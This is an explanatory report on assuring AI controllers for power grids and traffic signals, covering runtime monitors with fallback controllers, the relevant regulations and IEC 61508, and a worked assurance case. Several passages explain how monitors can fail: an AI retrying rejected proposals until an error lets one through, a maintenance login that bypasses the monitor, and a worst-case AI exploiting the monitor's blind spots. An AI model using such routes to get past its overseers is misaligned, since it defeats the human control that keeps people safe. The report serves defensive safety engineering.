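Power lines heat more slowly than inverters, so the calculation can use minutes as its unit of time. Suppose a line has a 90°C limit and warms by at most 2°C a minute. The monitor checks the line every minute, and the fallback controller needs 4 minutes to relieve it.

**switching temperature = limit − fastest warming × (time between checks + time the fallback needs)**

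**90 − 2 × (1 + 4) = 80°C**

In the worst case, the line is just below 80°C at one check, so the AI stays in control. A minute later the line has reached almost 82°C, and the monitor switches control to the fallback. The line warms by another 8 degrees while the fallback moves power elsewhere, and peaks just below 90°C.

At 85°C nothing has gone wrong yet, but it may already be too late to switch. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between an allowed state and a safe one with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is allowed because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because the brakes can't stop the car in time.

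A monitor that checks only one step ahead can switch to the fallback too late. If it checked only whether the line might pass 90°C in the next minute, it would leave the AI in control up to 88°C. The line could be at 90°C by the next check and reach 98°C before the fallback relieved it. Malik's layer has the same weakness, because it checks the loading after the next step but not whether the grid could still recover from there. Malik suggests checking several steps ahead as future work.

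### Whether the AI can change without a new safety case

The temperature calculation uses the line's fastest warming rate, the time between checks and the speed of the fallback. Retraining the AI's neural network changes none of these. If the figures are right, the line stays below 90°C even if the AI chooses its actions at random.

Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers can change the primary controller without repeating the verification, which is the main attraction of the design. A utility could accept a new model from its supplier every month without spending months on a new safety case. Damare and colleagues go further and retrain the neural network during operation, while the conventional controller is in charge. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a monitor.

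In Malik's stress test, two different AIs ran behind what appears to be the same safety layer. With one AI, the grid lasted 158 steps on average and loading peaked at 1.14. With the other, it lasted 200 steps and loading peaked at 0.85. If safety had depended on the layer alone, changing the AI would not have changed how long the grid survived. The layer had no proven safe fallback and did not check whether a fallback could still work.

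*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) gives the conditions under which an AI can change freely. A monitor first computes a set of permitted actions, and the AI may then choose any of them. Every action in the set must keep the equipment within its limits and leave the fallback able to recover it. The fallback needs its own proof, and the AI must have no route to the equipment that bypasses the monitor. A maintenance login that lets the AI write setpoints directly, for example, would invalidate the argument.

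Checking proposals one at a time can break the guarantee even when each check looks reliable. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and the AI keeps trying until one gets through. If it has ten unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts one is:

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent**

With 50 proposals the chance is 92 per cent. The increase depends on how the monitor's errors are related. With ten proposals, the risk stays at 5 per cent if the monitor is wrong about all of them at the same moments, but reaches 50 per cent in the worst case. So an update that teaches the AI to try again after a refusal could multiply the risk even if the monitor is unchanged. Malik's layer avoids this problem by replacing a rejected action immediately.

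Wan and colleagues recommend calculating the permitted set without randomness, because small chances of error add up over many decisions. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of error at each check allows up to a 53 per cent chance of at least one error in a year. Without randomness, the remaining risk lies in the measurements and the proof of the fallback.

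### When the monitor cannot tell two states apart

A monitor often has to estimate what it can't measure. Suppose a power line has no temperature sensor, so software estimates its temperature from the current and data from the nearest weather station. For the same readings, the line could be at 70°C on a windy hillside or 85°C in a sheltered valley. If the AI proposes to send more power through the line, doing so would be safe at 70°C but dangerous at 85°C.

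Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor can do well in both cases:

**α + β + δ ≥ 1**

Here α (no longer the constant in the barrier condition) is the highest acceptable chance of permitting a dangerous action when the line is hot, and β is the chance of refusing the same action when the line is cool and the action is harmless. The last term, δ, measures how well the readings separate the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

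If a hot line and a cool line give identical readings, the monitor has to treat them alike. If it permits the action 30 per cent of the time on a hot line, it refuses 70 per cent of the time on a cool one, so its two error rates add up to 1. Better readings let it permit the action more often on a cool line than on a hot one, but the two permission rates can differ by at most δ. If δ is 0.3 and the accepted risk of permitting the action on a hot line is 1 per cent, the monitor can permit at most 31 per cent of the harmless requests and has to refuse at least 69 per cent.

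The proof is short and hard to fault. It assumes only that the monitor bases its decisions on its readings, so a better algorithm using the same readings would not help. Engineers can get around the problem by fitting a thermometer, which raises δ, by permitting only a smaller increase in power that is safe at both temperatures, or by restricting the line's use so that it never reaches 85°C. Otherwise the monitor has to hand control to the fallback.

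Poor visibility therefore doesn't by itself rule out retraining the AI freely, since a monitor can treat any line whose temperature is uncertain as hot. This doesn't work if the estimate of uncertainty depended on how the old AI behaved. Suppose engineers compare the software's temperature estimates with a test thermometer for a year and find errors of no more than 3 degrees, but the old AI never loaded the line above 60 per cent during that year. If its successor runs the line at 95 per cent, where the errors reach 8 degrees, the monitor's margin will be too small even though its code hasn't changed.

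Wan and colleagues rule this out by requiring the estimate's accuracy to hold for every possible AI. They note that error bounds fitted to one controller's normal operation may not meet this condition. Engineers would have to test the estimates across everything the equipment could be made to do. If the monitor and the AI also share a faulty sensor, both can be wrong at the same time.

The proof covers every possible AI, even one that has access to the true temperature and the monitor's mistakes and always picks the worst action the monitor will allow. A real controller rarely behaves that badly, so a weaker monitor might be safe enough in practice. But the safety case would then depend on how that particular AI behaves, and the utility would need new evidence after each update.

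A more practical weakness is that Wan and colleagues count frequent use of the fallback as poor performance, not as a loss of safety. That is fair for a delivery robot that stops too often. But if a grid's fallback disconnects customers, a bad AI could black out a district every afternoon without ever overheating a line. A safety case for that grid would need a limit on how often the fallback acts, and that frequency does depend on the AI.

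Their result also covers only a single monitor. Suppose two AIs control neighbouring areas, and each requests to send another 50 megawatts along a shared line that has 60 megawatts of spare capacity. Either request is safe alone, so separate monitors could approve both, even though together they exceed the spare capacity. The monitors would need a shared limit, or each would have to leave part of the capacity for the other.

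### Faults in the model and the switching rule

The 80°C rule is only as reliable as the figures used to set it. If the wind drops and the line warms by 3°C a minute instead of 2, it can reach 95°C before the fallback relieves it, and no change to the AI would correct this.

A model can also leave out an event. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European case, with no AI involved, in which a switch opened and split a substation in two. Power moved to other lines and overloaded them, and the grid broke into two parts within 20 seconds. Engineers knew the switch could fail, but their study models were not detailed enough to include that failure. A safety layer using the same models would have missed it too.

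A safety layer could test each proposed action under worse conditions than expected and permit only actions that pass every test. Grid2Op's documentation shows how to repeat a simulation with demand up to 10 per cent higher, or with one of several lines disconnected. The extra tests would take more computing time, and the layer would veto actions more often.

A safety filter's computing time can itself be a hazard. Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter may have to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, with no guarantee of finishing in time. They did most of the analysis for their own monitor in advance. On a mobile robot, the monitor's slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

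A switching rule can also pass control back and forth between the AI and the fallback. The fallback cools the line to 79°C, the AI takes over and raises the load, and the line reaches 80°C again within a minute. This switching wears out equipment, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The usual remedy is to return control to the AI only at a lower temperature. From 74°C, for example, the line needs at least three minutes to reach 80°C. Damare and colleagues similarly return control only when the margin would last for several more steps at its current rate of change.

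The 80°C rule can also be too cautious. If the line normally runs at 82°C on summer afternoons, the rule shuts the AI out when the grid is busiest and the AI may be most useful. Speeding up the fallback would be safer than raising the threshold, which operators would be tempted to do. If the fallback needed 2 minutes instead of 4, the AI could keep control until 84°C. Jäger and colleagues reduce over-caution by giving the monitor several fallback controllers to choose from, because one may be able to recover from a state that another can't.

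The hardest hazards to handle are those the rule omits. Malik's layer checks line loading and, according to the main text, whether an action would split the grid. Before the Iberian blackout, a layer like this would probably have approved every line the operators switched in, because extra lines rarely cause overloads, and the voltage would still have risen. Engineers can now add a voltage limit, but they learned to do so from the blackout.

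Writing the rules is still a largely unsolved problem for newer kinds of AI. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) put a Simplex layer beneath systems that use large language models and similar AI, and do not let these models control equipment directly. They list writing specifications as an open research problem. They suggest that AI could help by drafting requirements and pointing out missing assumptions, as long as something other than the AI checks the result. Such checks can show that a requirement is consistent and that the system meets it, but they are less likely to reveal a hazard that the requirements omit.

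## What official rules require of AI in control systems

Three recent official texts deal directly with AI in infrastructure: guidance from nine security agencies, the European Union's AI Act, and an order from New York's utility regulator. None covers the signals in Beijing or Shanghai.

| | Joint guidance | EU AI Act | New York order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | 2024, with amendments in July 2026 | September 2026 |
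| Whom it binds | Nobody | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI, for infrastructure from December 2027 | The state's electric, gas and water utilities |
| Main duties | Keep people in the loop, test first, provide a way back to ordinary control | Manage risks, allow human oversight, make the system robust | Report every use of AI |
| What they have to show | Nothing to an outside body | A technical file and a signed declaration of conformity | An inventory, with policies and procedures |
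| Consequence of failure | None under the guidance itself | Fines, or removal from the market | The regulator's general powers |

### The joint guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the guidance with American, British, Canadian, Dutch, German and New Zealand partners. It is voluntary, but existing legal duties still apply, and a court or an insurer might ask after an accident whether a utility followed it.

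The agencies first want operators to check whether they need AI at all, since an established method may do the job. They illustrate this with a hypothetical plan to predict failures of an industrial generator. Its targets are 30 days' warning, 25 per cent less downtime, and data collection that uses no more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity. Targets this specific let an operator reject a product that misses them. But the example gives little detail on safety. False alarms only have to be "rare", and the only risk it names is replacing equipment too early. It leaves out the risk of missing a failure, which is more dangerous.

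Testing should start away from the live system. The agencies suggest rough simulations first, because they are quick to repeat, and then more realistic set-ups that include real control hardware. The AI should move to the live plant for further tests only after these stages. Malik's grid controller, which has run only in a simulator, is still at the first stage.

Once the AI is running, the operator needs thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. The agencies leave the figures to the operator. Each threshold must leave the fallback enough time to act, which is why control of the power line with a 90°C limit had to switch at 80°C.

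The agencies also prefer plants to push data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network. This works well for an AI that gives advice, but one that changes setpoints or opens breakers needs access to that network, so the preference is hard to meet with a learned controller. For AI inside a supplier's product, the agencies recommend contracts that describe the AI features and let the operator switch them off. The supplier should also tell the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly.

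The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models, which can produce plausible but false answers, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Models have improved since that advice was published in December 2025, but a lower average error rate is not enough to justify using one in a safety function. That also requires evidence about failures so rare that ordinary testing may never produce one.

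The guidance doesn't define a safety decision, so it is less clear which decisions count. A language model that closes a valve to stop a tank overflowing is plainly making one. If the model chooses a chlorine dose below a fixed cap, the cap prevents an overdose, but the model still decides whether the water gets enough chlorine to kill bacteria. A narrow reading of the term would allow this second use, while a broad one would require operators to keep language models from choosing setpoints like this at all.

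### Latency as a reason for human approval

The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. Latency is an odd reason to involve a human, since a person is nearly always slower than the software.

The guidance seems to be referring to the AI's own delays, since it warns elsewhere that AI may miss the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT) and that cloud systems can add delay. Suppose a pump fault leaves 60 seconds to respond. Detection takes 5 seconds and the valve takes 10, which leaves 45 for the decision. A model in a distant data centre usually answers in 2 seconds but takes 50 when the network is congested, which is too late. A local controller would avoid that delay, but requiring a person to spend 30 seconds checking the model's answer would lengthen the decision to 32 seconds normally and 80 during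 congestion.

Whether the advice works therefore depends on the process. It suits day-ahead planning, where the AI's delay hardly matters. A remote AI is too slow to do the job of a protective relay. The advice is harder to apply when an AI could act in time but a person couldn't. Taken literally, it discourages using AI in these cases, where its speed would be most useful.

The agencies are cautious because problems caused by an AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice, but they say to "limit" such control, not forbid it. For an AI that updates control logic, they suggest bringing in a person when the plant crosses a safety threshold, another sensor gives a warning or the plant changes state. An AI could then adjust pumps freely within a narrow pressure band and need approval only to leave it. This fits with NSA (2025), a summary of the guidance, which recommends a human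 in the loop for critical decisions. But the pressure band then has to protect the plant while nobody is checking, and the guidance gives no method for choosing it.

### When the AI Act treats AI as a safety component

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk, including safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

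The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads this rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, sets out three conditions that must all hold: the AI must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive.

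The same software can therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. The directive excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work. This may exempt small towns, although a faulty traffic signal can injure people there too.

The Commission reads "safety component" narrowly. The AI has to protect the infrastructure directly, for instance by detecting danger or limiting harm, and software that only improves efficiency or cost doesn't count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page on the draft, gives these examples:

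| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic analysis that does not directly trigger changes |
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Maintenance forecasts for pipelines that have independent safety systems |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
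| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to the control room |

The electricity examples are hard to apply. The Commission also excludes from the high-risk class an anomaly detector whose results a human operator checks, because it only adds to what the operator knows. But the high-risk detector in the table also only supports decisions. The Commission also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances over 15-minute intervals, though it accepts that a forecasting error could affect the grid's stability. These exclusions rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, and the evidence that operators do so reliably is weak.

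### A signal optimiser above an interlock

Suppose a European city installs an AI that sets how long traffic lights stay green, while a conventional controller and a conflict monitor prevent crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time. The city could argue that the AI's role is optimisation, since its purpose is to shorten journeys and the other equipment keeps people safe. The Commission excludes some gas and electricity software partly because separate systems handle safety.

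But the European Commission lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. In a related example, the Commission says a malfunction in a signal system that gives some road users priority could cause gridlock and block ambulances. A conflict monitor prevents neither. The European Union's original 2024 definition of a safety component also covered any component whose failure endangers people, even if its job was not to protect them.

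The July amendments changed that definition. European Union lawmakers wrote that it had been unclear, and that the term should cover only AI that could harm people's health, safety or property. An AI that can leave a queue of cars on a railway crossing could do such harm, so the optimiser probably counts as a safety component, and would be high-risk if the city is a critical entity. This isn't certain, because the Commission published its draft before lawmakers passed the amendment, and a court might give the interlock more weight.

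The city might avoid the high-risk class by having staff enter the AI's timings by hand, since the Commission excludes analysis that doesn't trigger changes itself. But at the pace of the Haidian system, staff would have no time to check the timings, so the city would avoid the Act's duties without making its roads safer.

### What high-risk AI has to do, and from when

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, usually the company that supplies the AI. For as long as the system is in use, the provider has to identify and reduce foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to test the AI against measures and probability thresholds it set beforehand. The Act doesn't set a threshold itself, so one provider might accept a broken signal limit once in 100,000 changes and another once in a billion.

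The EU AI Act requires the provider to design the AI so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. On a power grid, stopping the AI would mean handing over to a fallback controller. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every infrastructure command, so human supervision can be enough. For fast processes, this makes the law more permissive than the voluntary guidance.

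To be robust, the AI must withstand faults, errors and attacks, if necessary with backups or fail-safe plans. The organisation using the AI must also follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to intervene, and suspend the system if it finds a serious risk.

For infrastructure AI, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the technical file before the sale. Authorities can demand the file later and order the product off the market. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller firms face lower limits and each country decides how far fines apply to its public bodies. If the AI causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of finding out.

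These duties were to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the Omnibus's most consequential change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

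Systems already in use on the December date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could therefore install an AI in November 2027 and run it outside these rules indefinitely. The company would then have a reason to avoid design changes, even ones that make the system safer. If a supplier retrains its model every month, the system would stay exempt only as long as retraining doesn't count as a significant change.

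Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

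### New York's inventory

New York's Public Service Commission issued its order on 17 September 2026. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities had 60 days, until 16 November, to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses. They also had to disclose their policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with common AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and name the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

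The regulator's concerns include hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so the same list includes both chatbots that answer billing questions and software that opens breakers.

Most of the AI uses that utilities and the regulator have described are far from direct control. They include predicting outages, improving inspections, analysing drone data to manage vegetation and freeing up grid connections for large customers. The utility Consolidated Edison also uses AI to spot equipment problems before they affect the public.

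An inventory lets a regulator ask about systems it might otherwise not know about, though it doesn't limit what an AI may do. For safety, the most useful details would be whether each AI gives advice, changes setpoints or commands equipment, and what happens when it fails. Without them, the regulator could have an inventory with hundreds of lines and still not know which systems can hurt someone. The inventory excludes city traffic signals because the order covers only utilities.

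Neither account mentions a specific penalty, though the regulator has general powers to pursue a utility that disobeys its orders.

### How functional-safety standards treat learned components

Industrial engineers already had rules for equipment that people's safety depends on. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which companies follow by choice unless a law, a contract or another standard requires it. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. To find the level, engineers first work out how often the function may fail:

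**permitted chance of failure = tolerable frequency of harm ÷ frequency of dangerous faults**

Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and the company will tolerate an overflow once in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it at level 2.

| Level | Function that acts rarely: chance of failing when needed | Function in continuous use: average time between dangerous failures |
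|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

These figures suit hardware, which wears out at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain mistakes from the start, so the standard sets out methods for writing and checking it, which become stricter at higher levels. One method is to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. That doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can point to the numbers in it that keep the pressure below 10 bar. In the 2010 edition's tables of software methods, AI appears only as a way to correct faults, and the standard advises against it at levels 2 to 4.

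Testing can't easily fill this gap. Level 2 in continuous use requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A single junction would take 342 years to run that long. A city with 1,000 junctions could collect the hours in 125 days, but only if the junctions fail independently and the model stays the same. A monthly update would restart the count before the test was over. Engineers would also learn little from 3 million hours of ordinary traffic about how the AI behaves in an ice storm.

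Engineers usually avoid the problem by keeping the AI out of the safety function. The interlock then has to meet the integrity level, while the AI counts as an ordinary controller. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, classifies AI by how close it comes to a safety function, from AI that makes decisions within the function to AI that is too well separated to affect it. The report also groups AI technologies by how well existing safety standards can cover them. The same bodies have since worked on a fuller specification, TS 22440.

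Even with a separate interlock, the AI's quality matters because the calculation depends on how often the interlock has to act. IEC 61508 doesn't allow engineers to assume that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they treat it as safety equipment. Suppose a learned controller starts to overfill the tank once a month instead of once in 10 years. The same shut-off, failing once in 500 times, would let the tank overflow about once in 42 years instead of once in 5,000. So engineers who leave the AI outside the safety function still need evidence of how often the interlock will have to act.

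### Fixed rules and reasoned arguments

None of the three official texts requires an assurance case. The joint guidance has a chapter on "assurance frameworks", but it covers governance, audits and testing. The AI Act's technical file would hold much of the evidence for an assurance case, such as risk assessments and test results, but the provider doesn't have to set out a structured argument that this evidence shows the system is safe enough. New York's regulator asks for inventories and policies. IEC 61508 comes closer because it requires people independent of the work to assess whether the system achieves functional safety, but it doesn't require a structured argument either. Some standards for railway signalling and automated vehicles do require one.

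Fixed rules are easier to enforce than assurance cases. An inspector with a stopwatch can check whether a yellow light lasts 3.3 seconds, in a village or a large city, and the rule stays the same when the AI changes. Assurance cases need skilled people to write and review them. If each review takes one person three months, five reviewers can handle 20 a year, and a supplier that updates its model every month would need 12 of those reviews, enough to keep three reviewers busy. Critics of safety cases also say that companies can write them to win approval without looking hard for faults.

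Fixed rules cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. Spain's rule on reactive power, for example, made high voltage harder to control before the Iberian blackout. Writing new rules can also take years, as the missing European standards show, while AI models change within months.

A fixed rule can also measure the wrong thing. If the law required human approval for every AI command, an inspector could confirm from the logs that someone had clicked "accept", even if that person had only three seconds to check each one. An operator who instead had to argue that approval prevents harm would need to show how long a proper check takes and how many bad commands people catch.

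Regulators could use both fixed limits and assurance cases. A fixed limit suits a hazard that engineers understand and can measure, such as a short yellow light or an excessive chlorine dose. For hazards that depend on the site or on the AI's behaviour, such as queues reaching a particular railway crossing, the regulator could require the operator to explain how it looked for them and what stops each one. To save reviewers' time, the regulator could ask for a new assurance case only when a change affects something the old one relied on. The original case would then have to list everything it relies on, including the version of the model, the sensors and the speed of the fallback.

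## Building an assurance case for an AI signal controller, step by step

Suppose a city wants an AI to set the green times at 62 junctions, as many as the system in Beijing's Chaoyang district controls. The city and its figures are imaginary, but the equipment is ordinary. Each roadside cabinet holds the usual controller, with its fixed limits, and a separate conflict monitor. The AI runs on a server in the traffic centre, reads the road detectors and sends each controller requests to end one stage and begin another. If the AI's messages stop, the controller runs a fixed timing plan stored in its memory. Two officers watch all 62 junctions. Junction 41 feeds a short road that crosses a railway.

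### The top claim and its limits

Nobody can support the claim that the AI is safe, because nobody can test it in every situation. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to develop their January 2026 method for building assurance cases, which sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and offers narrower claims to choose from. One of these, the marginal claim, is that the AI is at least as safe as whatever it replaces, so engineers don't have to decide how safe is safe enough. But if the 62 junctions have 40 injury crashes a year, the count typically varies by about six through chance alone, which would hide a rise of four caused by the AI. The old timing plan may also never have had a safety case. Lee and colleagues found that studies often relied on a baseline without stating how well it had been assured.

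An "envelope-constrained" claim suits the city better. It covers only a tested range of conditions, and the system has to move to a safe state when it leaves that range:

**C0. The AI is acceptably safe to set green times at the 62 listed junctions while the operating conditions hold, and each junction returns to its fixed plan when they stop holding.**

The operating conditions are a named version of the model, at least nine in ten detectors working at the junction, messages arriving within two seconds, no ice warning, no road closure and no police directing traffic by hand. The equipment can detect, or an officer can declare, whether each condition is met. "Normal traffic" would not work as a condition because nobody could tell when it had ended.

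### The claims as a tree

```
C0  The AI is acceptably safe at the 62 junctions (in full above)
|
+-- C1  The team has found the hazards that matter
|
+-- C2  Within the operating conditions, each hazard is under control
|   +-- C2.1  Crossing streams get green together at most
|   |         once in 10 million junction-hours
|   |   +-- C2.1.1  The AI makes at most 0.01 unsafe requests an hour
|   |   +-- C2.1.2  The interlock misses at most 1 in 100,000 of them
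|   |   +-- C2.1.3  The AI and the interlock fail independently
|   +-- C2.2  Everyone has time to clear the junction
|   +-- C2.3  No queue reaches the railway at junction 41
|   +-- C2.4  Ambulances get a green in time
|   +-- C2.5  Nobody on foot waits longer than 90 seconds
|
+-- C3  Outside the conditions, the fixed plan takes over
|   +-- C3.1  The controller notices that a condition has ended
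|   +-- C3.2  The fixed plan is safe
|
+-- C4  The officers can do what the other claims need from them
+-- C5  An attacker who controls the AI cannot defeat C2.1 or C2.2
+-- C6  The claims stay true after the AI or the road changes
```

Much of this layout follows methods from the University of York. The division between C2 and C3 comes from SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, in which engineers argue separately about what happens inside and outside the intended conditions. AMLAS, another York method, covers only the learned component. The university's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* explains that an AMLAS case fits inside a SACE case. In this tree, the AMLAS case would go under C2.1.1.

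Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, combine these methods and add an ethical argument above them. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks, and the engineers have to show that no group bears only risk. At the 62 junctions, drivers on the main roads get shorter journeys, while pedestrians may wait longer to cross and gain nothing. A team that worked only from crash records could easily have left out C2.5. A maximum wait is one of the easier requirements to derive from an ethical principle, but Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning such principles into requirements.

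### From hazards to requirements

To find hazards, the team takes each thing the AI does and asks what would happen if it came too early, too late, in the wrong place or not at all. For instance, a green light that ends too late for the next junction can fill the road over the railway with traffic. The team needs a signal technician, an ambulance driver and someone from the railway, because traffic engineers alone would miss some hazards. If the team misses a hazard at this stage, there will be no claim for it under C2, however good the rest of the case is. Habli and colleagues mark a point like this with a small black square, which refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting the list of hazards.

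Each hazard then needs a requirement that someone can check. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. The hazard that firefighters miss a fire became three targets: locate it within 200 metres, report it within three hours and find 95 per cent of the fires in the satellite's images. The city's list looks like this:

| Hazard | Requirement | What enforces it | Evidence |
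|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing streams get green together | At most once in 10 million junction-hours | Controller's table of conflicts, then the conflict monitor | Bench tests, comparison of the two tables |
| A green starts before people or cars have cleared | Clearance times fit the road at all 62 junctions | Controller's timers | Survey of every crossing, stopwatch tests |
| A queue stands on the railway | Junction 41 stops sending cars when the queue comes within 42 metres of the tracks | Queue detector with its own wire to the controller | Tests with parked cars |
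| A red light holds up an ambulance | Green within 20 seconds on 95 per cent of approaches | Priority request that overrides the AI | 59 test drives |
| People tire of waiting and cross on red | No wait over 90 seconds | Limit in the controller | Controller logs |

The 42 metres come from counting the cars that can still arrive after the queue reaches the detector. The detector needs 4 seconds to tell a queue from a passing car, the yellow lasts 3 seconds, and the last car takes 6 seconds to reach the queue. One car arrives every 2 seconds, and each takes up 6 metres:

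**(4 + 3 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6.5, so 7 cars, which need 7 × 6 = 42 metres**

The test uses 59 drives because, if ambulances got a green light on only 95 per cent of approaches, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. So 59 drives without a failure support the requirement with 95 per cent confidence, provided they resemble real emergencies. If all 59 took place on quiet Sunday mornings, they would provide little evidence about the evening peak.

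### Conflicting greens

The requirement for C2.1 is too strict for the engineers to test directly, so they divide it into parts. An unsafe request is one that would give crossing streams green at the same time if the controller carried it out immediately. The interlock here is the controller's table and the conflict monitor together.

**rate of conflicting greens = unsafe requests per hour × share the interlock misses**

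**0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0000001, or 10⁻⁷ per hour**

That is once in about 1,140 years at one junction, or once in about 18 years across all 62. The case has to state which figure the city has accepted.

One miss in 100,000 is at the very edge of the highest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. A single device would struggle to reach it, but two can share the work. If the controller lets through 1 unsafe request in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those, the product is 1 in 100,000. The monitor's share is fairly easy to meet. If monitors break without warning once in a million hours and technicians test them every year, a broken one goes unnoticed for half a year on average:

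**chance that the monitor is broken when needed ≈ 8,760 hours ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0044, or 1 in 228**

Lee and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a barrier argument, because it relies on several independent safeguards. The multiplication is valid only if the AI, the controller and the monitor fail independently. Suppose an engineer leaves a conflicting pair out of the junction's table and copies that table into all three. The AI may then ask for the pair, since nothing marks it as forbidden, and neither safeguard will stop it. If 1 unsafe request in 1,000 is of this kind, the rate becomes:

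**0.01 × (0.001 + 0.00001) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour**

That is a hundred times higher and means a conflict somewhere in the city about every 67 days. The danger is realistic, because one of the controllers Gao and Liu tested had a table missing three pairs. The city can reduce it by having two engineers independently draw up the tables from the street layout.

### What twenty days of testing can show

Suppose the city runs the AI at all 62 junctions for 20 days and records no conflicting greens. If conflicts happen at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. After *T* hours without a failure, the engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence:

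**rate ≤ 3 ÷ T**

The trial covers 62 × 24 × 20 = 29,760 junction-hours, so it supports a rate of about 10⁻⁴ an hour. The requirement of 10⁻⁷ is a thousand times stricter. To support it from street testing alone, the city would need 30 million junction-hours, or about 55 years at 62 junctions. If a single conflict occurred in that time, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the test would have to last 87 years.

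The parts are much easier to test. At 0.01 unsafe requests an hour, the AI would make about 298 in the 20 days, enough to measure the rate to within about 11 per cent. Engineers can test the controller on a bench by sending it unsafe requests. To support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, they need 3,000 requests without a miss, which takes about four hours at one every 5 seconds.

But sending the same request 3,000 times would prove little, since a controller with a fixed table gives the same answer each time. Repetition helps find random faults, such as a sticking relay, but testing every pair of traffic movements is a better way to find mistakes in the table. A junction with eight separately controlled movements has only 28 pairs, so technicians can check them all in a few minutes.

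The calculation therefore supports putting most of the effort into design. A simple interlock replaces a rate that nobody could measure with two that engineers can measure in days. Testing can't establish independence, however, because no practical number of ordinary tests would rule out a rare shared cause. The engineers have to look for one in the wiring, the power supply and the history of the tables.

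### Evidence about the learned part

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method that divides the work on a learned component into six stages. Engineers write part of the safety argument at each stage, while they are still building the component, and return to an earlier stage if later tests go badly. The method requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned component in a car's emergency brake, reports that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

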